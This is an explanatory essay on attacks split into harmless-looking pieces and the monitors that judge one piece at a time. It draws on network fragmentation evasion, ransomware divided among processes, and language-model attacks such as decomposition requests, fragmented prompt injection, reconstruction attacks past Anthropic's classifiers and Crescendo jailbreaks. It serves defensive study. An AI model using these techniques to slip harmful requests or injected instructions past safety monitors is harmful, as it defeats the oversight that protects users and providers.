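# Attacks split into harmless-looking pieces, and monitors that judge one piece at a time

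## What is a split attack, and what does a span-level monitor see?

A split attack is an attack divided into pieces so that no single piece looks malicious. Intruders have spread such attacks over network packets, malware authors over separate processes, and users of AI chatbots over separate requests. A monitor is software that inspects traffic and flags what looks harmful. Split attacks exploit the fact that many monitors judge one piece at a time.

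Banks face this problem with cash deposits. As of September 2026, US banks had to report every cash transaction above $10,000, though the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A customer who wants to avoid the report might deposit $9,900 on several different days. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, addresses this case. Banks need not add up deposits from different business days for the cash report, so none of the deposits triggers one. Splitting the money to avoid the report is still illegal (the legal term is structuring), and FinCEN expects banks to run monitoring designed to detect it. That monitoring has to cover several days of deposits, because a teller can't detect the pattern from one deposit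 slip.

To add up a customer's deposits across branches, a bank must combine the branches' records and know whose cash it is. Under the manual for US bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, banks must treat one day's cash transactions at all their domestic branches as a single transaction if they know that the transactions are by or for the same person. Two companies with one owner count as separate customers unless the bank finds signs that they are one business, such as shared staff and a shared address. If a customer uses several banks, each sees only part of the pattern. An honest restaurant that takes in $9,500 every evening also makes deposits that look much like a structurer's, because structuring is unlawful for its purpose, which the ledger does not record.

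The analogy fails in one respect, because nobody has a way to assess five chatbot questions together that is as simple as adding up cash.

### The terms

A span is the unit a monitor judges at a time, such as a packet, a message, a document or the output of a tool. A span-level monitor judges each span on its own. A fragment is one piece of a split attack, and reassembly is the step where someone or something combines the fragments and makes the harm possible. Aggregate-context monitoring means judging many spans together, within one conversation or across several. It often requires a stateful monitor, which keeps a record of earlier activity and uses it in later judgements.

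Splitting an attack does not by itself defeat a span-level monitor. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) points out that a fragment can still contain a suspicious word or a visible link to stolen data. The hard case is what the paper calls local benignness, where every fragment looks harmless to the monitor and only the assembled whole is harmful.

Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are language models that run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a call to a tool, such as a web search or an email program (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). The tool's output then joins the conversation for the next step. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes these calls on. *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, treats the harness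 as the natural place to enforce rules because every action the model proposes has to pass through it. The harness may not be able to control what a remote service does after the call.

The monitor in such a system is often a guard model, a language model trained to read a policy and a text and label the text safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are examples. Guard models tend to be limited to the harms they were built to detect. Those that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for prompt injection.

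Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user's wishes. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the screening software to approve them. The software may obey the line instead of reading it as part of the CV. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the weakness to the models themselves, which have no built-in distinction between data and instructions.

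Even an injection in one piece can be hard to judge out of context. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a document with a sentence asking the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. An agent that obeys the sentence has followed an injection if the user wanted a summary, but a legitimate instruction if the user told it to carry out the document's instructions. A monitor that reads the sentence without the user's request can't tell the two cases apart.

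### Three questions that sort split attacks

Split attacks differ in who supplies the pieces. In a decomposition attack, the user divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) described an early version called Mosaic Prompts, in which a user puts permissible requests to a model in separate contexts and combines the answers into the forbidden result. In a fragmented prompt injection, an outsider spreads an instruction over several places that somebody else's agent will read. A provider can respond to a decomposition attack by suspending the user's account, but in a fragmented injection the user whose agent reads the pieces is the victim. Some set-ups fit neither description neatly. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the attacker issues the user's task and also controls some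 of the tools.

The pieces of a split attack may sit in one prompt, in several turns of a conversation, in separate sessions, or in documents, tool outputs and the messages of different agents. *Divide and Inject* (2026) put an outsider's fragments into a single retrieved text in its main experiments and into separate tool outputs in another. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) used 24 real cyber-incident campaigns to build test cases with fragments in different sessions. Hu and Wang spread theirs across the messages of three agents. The location of the fragments determines how widely a monitor has to read. Reading a whole conversation covers fragments spread over its turns, but doesn't help against fragments in separate sessions unless something links those sessions.

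The target model, another agent, or the attacker can reassemble the pieces. In *Divide and Inject*, the agent that reads the fragments also puts the instruction back together. In the system that Hu and Wang study, a final agent assembles what the others wrote. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker outside the system has access to a strong model with safeguards and a weak one without. The strong model answers the harmless-looking questions, and the weak model, on the attacker's own computer, combines the answers. The researchers call the gain from using the strong model "misuse uplift". If the weak model alone completed 20% of a set of harmful tasks and the attacker completed 60% with the strong model's help, the uplift would be 40 percentage points.

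### Why the place of reassembly limits every monitor

If the target model reassembles the attack, all the fragments must be in its context together at some point, because it can combine only what it has read. A monitor that reads the same context therefore has access to the whole attack, though it may still fail to flag it.

When another agent combines the pieces, the evidence is in that agent's input, or in the finished object before it runs. A monitor that checks the messages of Hu and Wang's three agents one by one reads three ordinary-looking passages of a report. A check after assembly can examine the whole program, although it may first have to decode the text to recognise it as a program.

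This is no longer possible if the attacker combines the answers outside the system. The finished product then never appears on the provider's servers, so even a perfect monitor that read everything there could only infer it from the fragments. The provider may not have all the fragments either, because the attacker can take some questions to a competitor or a library. To connect the fragments it does have, the provider needs a way to tell which requests belong together. Brown and colleagues assume that each user has a stable account, but concede that attackers may rotate accounts.

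The defender in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* has an unusually wide view, seeing every thought, action and observation of every agent during the run. But the fragments are encrypted, and the assembler that decrypts and joins them runs afterwards, out of the defender's sight. The defender can only notice that something is wrong with the run and stop it before the agents' memory reaches the assembler.

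| Source | Who supplies the pieces | Where they lie | Who reassembles them | The most a monitor could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues | User | Separate contexts | The user, outside | Requests and answers |
| Brown and colleagues | User | Independent queries | The attacker's own weak model | Requests and answers, if an account links them |
| *Divide and Inject* | Outsider | One retrieved text, or several tool outputs | The target agent | Everything the agent read |
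| Hu and Wang | Attacker who controls the fragments' content | Messages of three agents | A final agent | The assembled object before it runs |
| *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Attacker who sets the task and controls some tools | Tool outputs of several agents | A component outside the monitor's view | Every agent's events, without the assembly |

### Encoding, persuasion and long chains of actions

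Attackers often combine splitting with other methods, whose effects are easy to confuse. Encoding a message, for instance in Base64, a standard way of turning data into letters and digits, changes how it looks but can leave it in one piece. A monitor that decodes the span then has the entire message, whereas decoding a fragment of a split message recovers only that fragment. Chang and colleagues list fragmentation and the need for decoding as separate properties of an attack, and Glukhov and colleagues give each its own argument. The two together are worse than either alone, because a monitor can have all the pieces in view and still be unable to read them.

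Brown and colleagues test decomposition attacks alongside Crescendo, a jailbreak that relies on gradual persuasion. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safety training forbids. Crescendo starts innocently and moves in small steps, over several turns, towards a request that the model would have refused at the outset. If it works, the conversation ends in a harmful answer that a monitor could flag from that answer alone, whereas a decomposition attack may never produce a harmful answer.

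A long chain of actions can also look like a split attack. Chang and colleagues count a single web page containing instructions for many steps as one payload, because the attacker's whole instruction is in one place. *AGATE* instead considers the agent's actions in the same sort of event, where reading a file, editing a configuration and forwarding a message may each be legitimate while the combination is not. Both descriptions are right, because whether an attack is split depends on the span the monitor judges. The attack is in one piece for a monitor that reads web pages, but in several for one that reads tool calls one at a time.

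### Thresholds, false positives and AUC

Most monitors give each case a suspicion score, and the operator picks the threshold at which the monitor flags a case. For example, a monitor might score nine cases on a scale from 1 to 10. The four attacks score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the five harmless cases score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

With the threshold at 6, the monitor catches three of the four attacks, a catch rate of 75%, and flags one of the five harmless cases, a false-positive rate of 20%. At a threshold of 3, it catches every attack, but the false-positive rate rises to 60%. At 9, it flags no harmless cases but catches only one of the four attacks.

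AUC is the chance that the monitor gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless case, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Four attacks and five harmless cases make 20 pairs, and the attack has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would get 1. Some papers call it AUROC.

Attacks are much rarer in real traffic than in the nine test cases. If 100 conversations in 100,000 were attacks, the same monitor with its threshold at 6 would catch 75 of them and flag 19,980 harmless ones, so about one flag in 270 would be real. Researchers therefore often fix the false-positive rate first and then measure how many attacks the monitor catches. Pramod and colleagues allow a rate below 10%, and Hu and Wang usually set their blocking monitors at 5%. Both limits are high for a service with millions of users. These figures don't show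 when a flag came, so Pramod and colleagues also check whether it falls inside a "harm window", between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the goal.

The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the whole goal, measures the whole system and not just the monitor. A low rate may only mean that the model was bad at following the attacker's plan. With no defence, Hu and Wang's attack succeeded in 58% of runs on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and in every run on the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

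All these numbers depend on the size of the span. *SpanGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, divides text into blocks at breaks in meaning and has a language model judge each block. With these blocks, the attack success rate was 2.06%. When the same judge worked sentence by sentence, the rate rose to 21.65%, and the judge made 114.4 decisions per task instead of 36.8. The attack success rate likely rose because dividing text by sentence splits instructions that the attacker had left whole.

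More decisions also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each decision had a false-positive rate of 1% and the errors were independent, a harmless task with 37 decisions would set off at least one alarm 31% of the time, and a task with 114 decisions 68% of the time. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of prompt injection in long documents, found that with smaller segments, detectors missed fewer attacks but had substantially higher false-positive rates. No detector balanced the two well at any segment size.

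## What did network and malware defenders learn from split attacks?

Computer networks split almost everything they carry, so network defenders had to deal with split attacks long before anyone used a chatbot. Data travels in packets, small blocks that each begin with a header giving the sender's and recipient's addresses. Some links accept only small packets, so the Internet Protocol (IP) allows a larger packet to be split into several IP fragments. Each fragment carries an offset, a number giving its data's position in the original packet.

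TCP, another protocol, also cuts a long stream of data, such as a web page, into numbered segments, each of which travels inside an IP packet. The receiving machine, or host, uses the offsets to rebuild packets and the TCP numbers to rebuild the stream. Pieces can arrive in any order, so the host stores the early ones until the missing ones arrive.

A network intrusion detection system is a monitor that reads copies of this traffic. Many such systems search it for signatures, which are strings of text known from earlier attacks. Suppose the signature is "pineapple", and one packet ends in "pine" while the next begins with "apple". A monitor that searches packets one by one finds no match, although the program on the host receives the whole word. The monitor could keep the last eight letters of each packet and put them in front of the next, which needs hardly any memory but works only while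 the packets arrive in order. To catch the word reliably, the monitor has to reassemble the stream as the host does.

### What four monitors missed in 1998

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Ptacek and Newsham tested whether four popular monitors then on sale (RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and NFR) could do this. They sent a machine running the FreeBSD operating system a string that imitated a known attack on web servers. For each test, they changed how they sent the string, then recorded what text the machine received and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

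All four products detected the string when it travelled in a single TCP segment. They also detected it when each character had its own segment, as long as the segments came in order. But none of them raised an alarm in any of the tests with IP fragments, even when the fragments were complete and in order. NFR's code could reassemble a fragmented packet, as Ptacek and Newsham confirmed with a simpler protocol, but it couldn't search a TCP stream that had arrived in fragmented packets.

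More complete software could fix these faults. Ptacek and Newsham warned against ranking the products by how many tests they failed, because one bug could make a whole group of tests fail. Their larger argument was that a problem remains even when the monitor can reassemble traffic. The monitor is a different machine from the host, often at a different point on the network, and it works from copies of packets. A copy doesn't show whether the host received the packet, had enough memory to store it, or accepted it as valid.

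Ptacek and Newsham called it insertion when the monitor accepts a packet that the host rejects. The monitor then reads extra text, which can break up a signature. They called it evasion when the monitor rejects a packet that the host accepts, and so misses text. A stricter monitor is less exposed to insertion but more exposed to evasion, and a laxer one is the opposite. To avoid both, the monitor has to be exactly as strict as the host.

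### When two machines read different words

Overlapping pieces show how hard that is. Suppose one piece puts the letters "pine" in the first four places of a message, another puts "crab" in the same four places, and a third adds "apple" after them. A host that keeps the older data reads "pineapple", and a host that prefers the newer data reads "crabapple". The specifications of TCP and version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) neither forbid such overlaps nor prescribe which data to keep (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025, *Overlapping data in network protocols*), so neither host is making a mistake. In 1998, Windows NT and Solaris always kept the older fragment's data, while Linux and several other systems preferred the newer data in some positions. A monitor that applied one rule to every host would misread the traffic to some of them.

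Most overlaps are harmless. They usually occur when a sender resends a piece that seems to have been lost, and the repeated data is identical. Conflicting overlaps are rare, so a monitor could raise an alarm at each one. Ptacek and Newsham thought this was better than nothing, but noted that the administrator would learn only that some attack was under way, not which one. In 2001, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich added in *Network Intrusion Detection* that real traffic contains a fair amount of strange but innocent material, including conflicting overlaps, so the alarm would often be false.

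A monitor could also follow every possible reading. Handley and colleagues accept this where the number of readings stays small. At the start of a remote login, for instance, it may be unclear whether the host uses Backspace or Delete to erase a letter. The monitor can keep two versions of the text, one of which will be right however long the login lasts. But if each new piece is ambiguous independently of the others, the versions multiply. Four letters with two possible readings each give 16 versions, and 20 give more than a million, so an attacker could exhaust the monitor's memory with a short message.

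### Rewriting the traffic

Handley and colleagues proposed a different solution, a device called a traffic normaliser that all incoming traffic must pass through before it reaches the monitor or the host. When two copies of a TCP segment disagree, the normaliser can replace the data in the later copy with that from the earlier one. It also reassembles IP fragments and sends the packet on whole, or splits it again cleanly if it is too large. Only one version gets through, so it doesn't matter which copy the host would have used.

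The researchers looked for the ambiguities by going through the headers of four protocols field by field. They listed 73 possible corrections, and their program, *norm*, implemented 54 of them. On a recording of 100,000 packets from the internet link of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, it made 112,308 corrections, more than one per packet on average. Most were routine changes to header fields in ordinary traffic, so removing the rare malicious ambiguity meant altering nearly all the traffic.

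Some of those changes have side effects. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many more routers it can pass through, and a packet with a low counter may reach the monitor but not the host. The normaliser can raise the counter so the packet gets through. But this stops traceroute, a common tool for finding network faults, from working across the normaliser, because traceroute sends packets with low counters on purpose. Handley and colleagues left such decisions to each site, because a university with many network researchers might decide differently from a bank.

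Checking packets slowed *norm* moderately in normal use. On a PC that cost less than $1,000, it could copy about 727,000 packets a second without inspecting them, and about 101,000 a second with all its checks switched on. With the checks on, it handled 397 megabits a second, enough for a link carrying 100 megabits a second in each direction. The test measured only the work of processing packets in memory, not the time needed to receive and send them.

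Handling fragments took much more time and memory. The researchers broke the same recording into about three million tiny fragments and shuffled them. When they shuffled over stretches of 100 fragments, *norm* delivered 39 megabits a second of reassembled traffic and held 70 incomplete packets at a time. With stretches of 2,000, output fell to 19 megabits a second, less than a twentieth of the normal rate, and *norm* held 335 incomplete packets. The traffic's content was the same in both tests, but the pieces of each packet were further apart in the second, so the normaliser had to store and search more.

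### The price of remembering

An attacker can use up a monitor's memory by sending pieces of packets and never completing them. Ptacek and Newsham noted that a monitor runs out of memory if it deletes old data too slowly, but loses data it still needs if it deletes too quickly. It also has to discard an incomplete packet at the same moment as the host. If it does so earlier, it misses a packet that the host later completes, and if it does so later, it may assemble one that the host has already discarded.

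For IP fragments, Handley and colleagues found a defence that needs only a fixed amount of memory. When that memory is full, the normaliser discards the oldest fragments. Fragments of one packet normally arrive close together, so an attacker has to send fragments at a very high rate to push out legitimate ones. IP also doesn't guarantee delivery of every packet, and senders can cope with an occasional loss.

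If memory still runs out, the effect depends on where the device sits. A passive monitor only reads copies of the traffic, so if it crashes, the traffic continues uninspected, which engineers call failing open. Traffic has to pass through a normaliser, so a normaliser can fail closed, stopping the traffic when it crashes. This prevents an attack from slipping past, but lets an attacker cut off legitimate users by overloading the device. Handley and colleagues therefore had an overloaded normaliser drop connections that showed no sign of progress and keep the others.

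A monitor that restarts for an update also loses its record of every open connection. An attacker who keeps a connection open long enough can expect such a restart. The normaliser could block all traffic from connections it has no record of, but this would cut off innocent users at every restart. If it instead started a new record for each one, an attacker could fill its memory by sending a flood of packets from invented connections.

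The researchers' solution uses the host's record of connections to replace the one the normaliser lost. When a packet from outside seems to belong to a connection the normaliser has no record of, the normaliser removes the packet's data and forwards the rest as a routine check that the connection is still alive. If the connection is real, the host confirms it, and the normaliser starts a record. TCP then resends the removed data, because the host never acknowledged it. If the connection is fake, the host rejects the packet or doesn't reply, and the normaliser stores nothing.

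This doesn't recover everything. The two ends of a TCP connection can agree at the start on a scale for the amount of data the receiver will accept, and they never repeat the agreement, so a restarted normaliser can't reliably infer the scale. Handley and colleagues knew of only two remedies. The normaliser could store the scale permanently, or it could forbid scaling altogether, which slows down fast connections over long distances.

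### Learning how each host behaves

A defender can also leave the traffic unchanged and give the monitor information about the hosts. A mapping program can probe the machines on a network in advance and record how each one handles ambiguous packets. The monitor then looks up a packet's recipient and interprets the packet as that machine would. This avoids the side effects of rewriting traffic and adds little processing while the monitor runs.

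The records are hard to keep complete and current. Handley and colleagues doubted whether anyone could build such a database for a large site, since the monitor would need a model of every variant of every operating system and application in use. Two widely used monitors, Suricata and Snort, adopted a simpler version, in which an administrator can assign each host one of several reassembly policies that imitate families of operating systems. Zeek, another popular monitor, uses a single policy for all hosts and can raise an alarm when it finds overlapping data.

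The policies in Suricata and Snort are based on tests that Novak and Sturges published in 2005 and 2007. In *Overlapping data in network protocols*, Aubard and colleagues compared the three monitors with recent versions of Windows, Linux, Solaris and two other systems to see how well the policies still fit. They found that all three monitors were still vulnerable to both insertion and evasion. They say nobody had checked whether the monitors matched the hosts since Ptacek and Newsham raised the problem in 1998.

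*Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (Aubard, Mazel and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger follow-up test by the same group. Their tool generated every possible arrangement of two or three pieces, placed each in several contexts, and recorded the result. This gave 10,362 test cases for each version of IP and 4,642 for TCP. For IPv4 alone, the researchers found 15 different behaviours, and five of the six operating system families had changed at least one of their policies within ten years. Release 9 of Debian, a version of Linux, gave the same result as release 8 in only 44% of the IPv4 cases.

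Snort's default policy for IP imitates an old version of Linux, and it handled 66% of the IPv4 cases differently from the latest Debian. TCP handling had changed less. Snort and Suricata differed from FreeBSD in at most 4% of the TCP cases, but from the related NetBSD in 25% to 29%. Zeek matched Windows in every TCP case because both always keep the oldest data. The researchers tested Snort and Suricata with their default settings because they considered it too costly for most organisations to configure a policy for each machine.

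These percentages give every constructed arrangement the same weight, and ordinary traffic contains few conflicting overlaps, so they don't mean that Snort misses 66% of attacks. An attacker also has to work out which systems the host and the monitor use, and the monitor can search only unencrypted text. But the attacker needs only one arrangement that the two machines reassemble differently, so even a 2% disagreement can let an attack through.

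The researchers also asked whether a host's treatment of three overlapping pieces can be predicted from its treatment of every pair. Suricata and Snort are built on the assumption that it can. The assumption held for only 25 of the 61 protocol implementations tested, even though each host follows fixed rules. Aubard and colleagues recommend that monitors no longer apply rules for pairs to larger sets.

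Some of the errors were bugs unrelated to differences between machines. Suricata and Snort sometimes left a hole in the packet they rebuilt and failed to match a signature in the missing part. Suricata's developers partly fixed this, but Snort's had not fixed it when the paper appeared. The operating system OpenBSD sometimes answered before all the fragments had arrived. Its developers had introduced that bug in 2018 when they added a faster check for whether a packet was complete, which was meant to protect the system from floods of fragments. They have since fixed the bug.

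### Forbidding overlaps

The standard *Handling of Overlapping IPv6 Fragments* (Krishnan, 2009) forbids senders to create overlapping fragments in IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol. A host that receives some must silently discard the whole packet, so it doesn't have to choose which copy of the overlapping data to keep. The ban affects honest users little, because they have hardly any reason to send overlapping fragments.

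The rule originally also covered fragments of the packet that had not yet arrived (RFC Editor, *RFC Errata*, 2012). To obey it, a host would have had to remember every packet it had rejected and check for late fragments. An official correction dropped this requirement. Michal (2020), replying to a question on a Linux networking mailing list, explained that the requirement was too complicated to implement, would have made hosts easier to overload, and could have led them to discard legitimate new fragments. Even banning ambiguous input had required extra memory, and the correction made the standard less strict to avoid this.

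The ban has also proved hard to enforce. *A New Model for Testing IPv6 Fragment Handling* (Di Paolo, Bassetti and Spognardi, 2023) checked how operating systems treat overlapping fragments. According to Aubard and colleagues, none of the Linux, Windows and BSD systems in that study complied fully. In Aubard and colleagues' own tests, most operating systems ignored about 80% of the IPv6 cases, which made them behave much more alike than under IPv4. But Snort and Suricata reassembled IPv6 fragments by the same rules as IPv4 fragments, so they could assemble a message that the host had thrown away. Suricata matched any given operating system in at most 77% of the IPv6 cases, and Snort in at most 60%.

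| Approach | What the monitor relies on | Main cost | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following every reading | All possible versions of the text | Memory that can double with each ambiguous piece | The monitor runs out of memory before it finishes |
| Normalising traffic | One version, imposed on host and monitor alike | Stored fragments, slower traffic, broken diagnostic tools | Ambiguities that depend on the receiving program |
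| Learning how hosts behave | A profile of each host | Probing, and updating the profiles | Outdated profiles and wrong predictions for three or more pieces |
| Forbidding overlaps | Hosts that discard overlapping pieces | Changes to every host | Hosts and monitors that don't follow the rule |

### Malware shared among processes

Malware can also be split into several processes. A process is a running program, or part of one, that the operating system keeps separate from the rest. Many malware detectors watch what each process does, such as which files it opens and how often it changes them. A classifier trained on the behaviour of known malware and ordinary programs then labels the process harmless or malicious. One advantage over searching files for signatures is that malware authors can easily change how a program looks but find it harder to change what it must do.

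Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them, should be among the easiest kinds of malware to detect from its behavior, because it behaves very differently from most ordinary programs. De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues (2019), in *The Naked Sun*, chose it for that reason, as a difficult test for their attacks. They split the ransomware's work among a small group of cooperating processes, so that no single process showed the features that detectors look for. With 18 processes, their most effective attack lowered the accuracy of a state-of-the-art classifier from 98.6% to 0%. Their attacks also worked against commercial ransomware detectors whose inner workings they didn't know.

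The 0% accuracy figure presumably counts only the processes that took part in the attack, since a classifier that called everything harmless would still be right about the harmless ones. If so, the classifier labelled every process in the attack harmless. The figure doesn't show how many false alarms a better detector would raise.

Splitting has such a large effect because the detector judges each process separately. Suppose it flags any process that changes more than 200 files in a minute. A harmless backup program that changes 1,800 files in that time would be flagged. If it divides the work evenly among 18 helper processes, each changes 100 files, and the detector flags none of them. The detector could add up the files for the whole group, but it would then flag the backup program along with ransomware. To tell them apart, it would need more information, such as whether the user had installed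 the program and asked for a backup.

Unlike "pine" and "apple", each fragment in this case does some harm on its own. A process that encrypts a few of the victim's files has already done damage, but too little to stand out. Nobody has to reassemble the pieces, because the encrypted files all collect on the same disk. A monitor could therefore watch the whole disk and count how many files change, whichever process changes them, but it would still have to distinguish the changes the user wanted from those the user didn't.

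### Linking events in a provenance graph

To judge cooperating processes as a group, a detector has to work out which ones belong together. A provenance graph helps by recording how events on a computer are connected. Its points are processes, files and network connections, and its links are actions such as starting a process or writing to a file. Suppose a browser saves a holiday photo, an image editor crops it and saves a copy, and an email program sends the copy to a friend. Separate records of the three programs show a download, an edit and an email. The graph connects them, so someone who starts from the email can trace the photo back to the website.

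The same links can connect processes that split an attack between them. One program may have started them all, or they may all read instructions from the same file. A detector can then add up what the group did, search the graph for a sequence of events known from earlier attacks, or compare the graph with a record of the computer's normal activity. Similar records can trace the files that an AI agent reads and writes.

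A provenance graph has the same memory problem as a store of fragments, but over a longer period. A busy computer produces events all day, and the detector can't keep them all in fast memory indefinitely. If it deletes a link after a week and the attacker waits for two, the next step appears unconnected to the earlier ones. Merging similar events saves space but loses details that might later matter. Deciding when to delete events is also harder than it is for a network monitor, because a program may use a file years after another program wrote it.

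Keeping a record of everything leads to false connections. A text editor might stay open all day, read 50 files and then save 50. If the record contains only the reading and writing, any of the 50 files read might have influenced any of the 50 files saved. That makes 2,500 possible connections, but only 50 are real if the user edited each file separately. Researchers call this problem dependency explosion. One suspicious file can then make everything the editor saved afterwards look suspicious. More detailed records, which follow the data inside the editor, would remove many false connections but take more computing power to collect.

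A complete graph is also not enough to determine whether the activity was malicious. A detector that compares whole graphs with normal activity may miss a few harmful steps among many ordinary ones, and an attacker can add ordinary steps to hide the harmful ones. A detector that reacts to smaller parts of the graph is likely to raise more false alarms, as prompt-injection detectors did with smaller segments.

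### What carries over to language models

Defenders in both fields did better when they reconstructed what the target would act on, whether that was the text a web server received or the combined effect of several processes. To do this, the monitor had to store earlier pieces and know something about the target. Attackers could then fill up the monitor's memory or wait until it discarded the earlier pieces. A stateful monitor for language models faces the same problems, since none of them depend on the content being code or network traffic.

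A monitor for a language model has one advantage over a network monitor. The service that runs the model can give the monitor exactly the text the model receives, in the same order, so there is no doubt about whether a message arrived or which of two copies the model read. The closest equivalent in network security is a monitor installed on the host. Handley and colleagues considered that option and agreed that it removes the ambiguity, but a site would have to install and maintain the monitor on every machine.

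The comparison between packets and chatbot requests fails when the pieces have to be joined. Packets carry addresses and position numbers, which show what belongs together and in what order. Two requests to a chatbot may come from the same account, but no number marks the second as the missing half of the first. Reassembling packets also gives a definite result, so Aubard and colleagues could have a host send back the text it had assembled and compare it with the monitor's version. Chatbot answers allow no such check, and nobody can list every way to combine them, although the researchers listed every combination for two or three overlapping packet pieces.

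Even in network traffic, some ambiguities depend on how the receiving program handles the text. In an example from Handley and colleagues, a sender transmits the word "robot" with the letter "b" marked as urgent. The receiving program may get "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. Both readings are valid, so the normaliser can't correct the packet without knowing those settings. The researchers expected little trouble from this, since the programs they knew kept one setting for the whole connection and the monitor could follow both readings. A sentence in ordinary language can have many more readings, and the one the model acts on may change with every sentence before it.

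The remedies are also harder to transfer to chatbots. A normaliser can discard one of two conflicting fragments, and a standard can forbid such fragments, because an honest connection shouldn't contain them. But honest users constantly ask chatbots for pieces of larger tasks. A provider that refused every question that might form part of something harmful would have to refuse almost every question.

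A host discards an incomplete packet after a time limit, so a monitor configured with that limit can safely delete its own copy once the limit passes. But someone who collects answers from a chatbot can keep them indefinitely. If the provider deletes its records after a month, it can't connect a question asked today with one asked two months ago, even though the person who asked both still has the answers.

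## Can a harmful request be hidden in pieces within one conversation?

When a user splits a harmful request within one conversation, every piece reaches the same model, and the provider can read them all. The attacker has to get past the model's safety training, which makes it refuse requests it recognises as harmful. Often there is also a separate filter that checks the prompts or the answers. The pieces can be in one prompt, spread over several turns, or scattered through a long document.

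### Pieces in a single prompt

Anthropic guards its Claude models with classifiers that block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, got past both. They spread a question in pieces through a larger, harmless-looking text and told the model to put the pieces together and answer. The researchers call this a reconstruction attack.

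The input classifier read the whole prompt, including every fragment, but missed the attack because it didn't recognise the scattered fragments as a question. Giving a monitor more text to read will therefore not necessarily help it catch such an attack.

Splitting the question doesn't hide the answer from the second classifier, so where necessary the attackers also told the model to disguise what it wrote. This extra work makes the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attack removed roughly 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Both attacks split the request and disguised the output, so the scores don't show how much of the loss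 came from splitting.

The researchers still worry about these attacks because the loss varied so much. The model lost 42 points under one attack and 25 under another, so somebody can probably find a third that causes a smaller loss. Whether a weakened model is worth attacking also depends on how much misuse uplift remains. If the guarded model is far ahead of the unguarded ones, it may still be the better source after such a loss.

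Anthropic's remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues had noticed that reconstruction attacks often become easier to detect once the model starts to answer, because the model tends to reassemble the fragments in ways that look like a cipher.

### Persuasion over several turns

Much of the evidence on longer conversations comes from attacks that persuade the model instead of splitting a request. The best known is Crescendo, a gradual jailbreak. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) tested it on ChatGPT, two Gemini models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Anthropic's chatbot, and reported high success rates on all of them. They also built an automated version, which did 29 to 61% better than other jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and 49 to 71% better on Gemini Pro.

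Researchers at the data company Scale AI had people attack models by hand, using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). According to the abstract, the human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. This comparison changed both the number of turns and the attacker, and a skilled person may find a weakness that a program misses even in a single turn.

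Other comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks have similar problems. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo on a model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. In earlier research, various single-turn attacks succeeded against this defence 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, but each could use up to ten turns and go back ten times to try a different message. In *AutoAdv* (2025), attacks succeeded 86% of the time with five turns and 35% with one, but the attacking program revised its approach after each reply, so the longer attacks had more information as well as more turns.

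*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) isolated the effect of turns by sending the same prompts as a single message and over several turns, and found a much smaller difference. On average, the prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time as a single message and 24.1% over several turns. Individual models differed more. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single message, and some worked only as a single message. *M2S* (2025) merged each of a set of human-written multi-turn jailbreaks into one prompt, which kept much of its effect.

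*Jigsaw Puzzles* (2024) made a similar comparison with a request that was actually split into pieces. Sending the pieces over several turns worked better than sending them all in one message, which the researchers attribute to the model's safeguards reacting when all the pieces arrive together. The single message still worked fairly often on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4. It worked better when the researchers wrote it as an imitation of the whole conversation, including typical replies from the model, than when they simply listed the pieces. By the last turn of the real conversation, the model also has all the pieces in its context, so part of the advantage of using several turns probably comes from the cooperative replies between the pieces.

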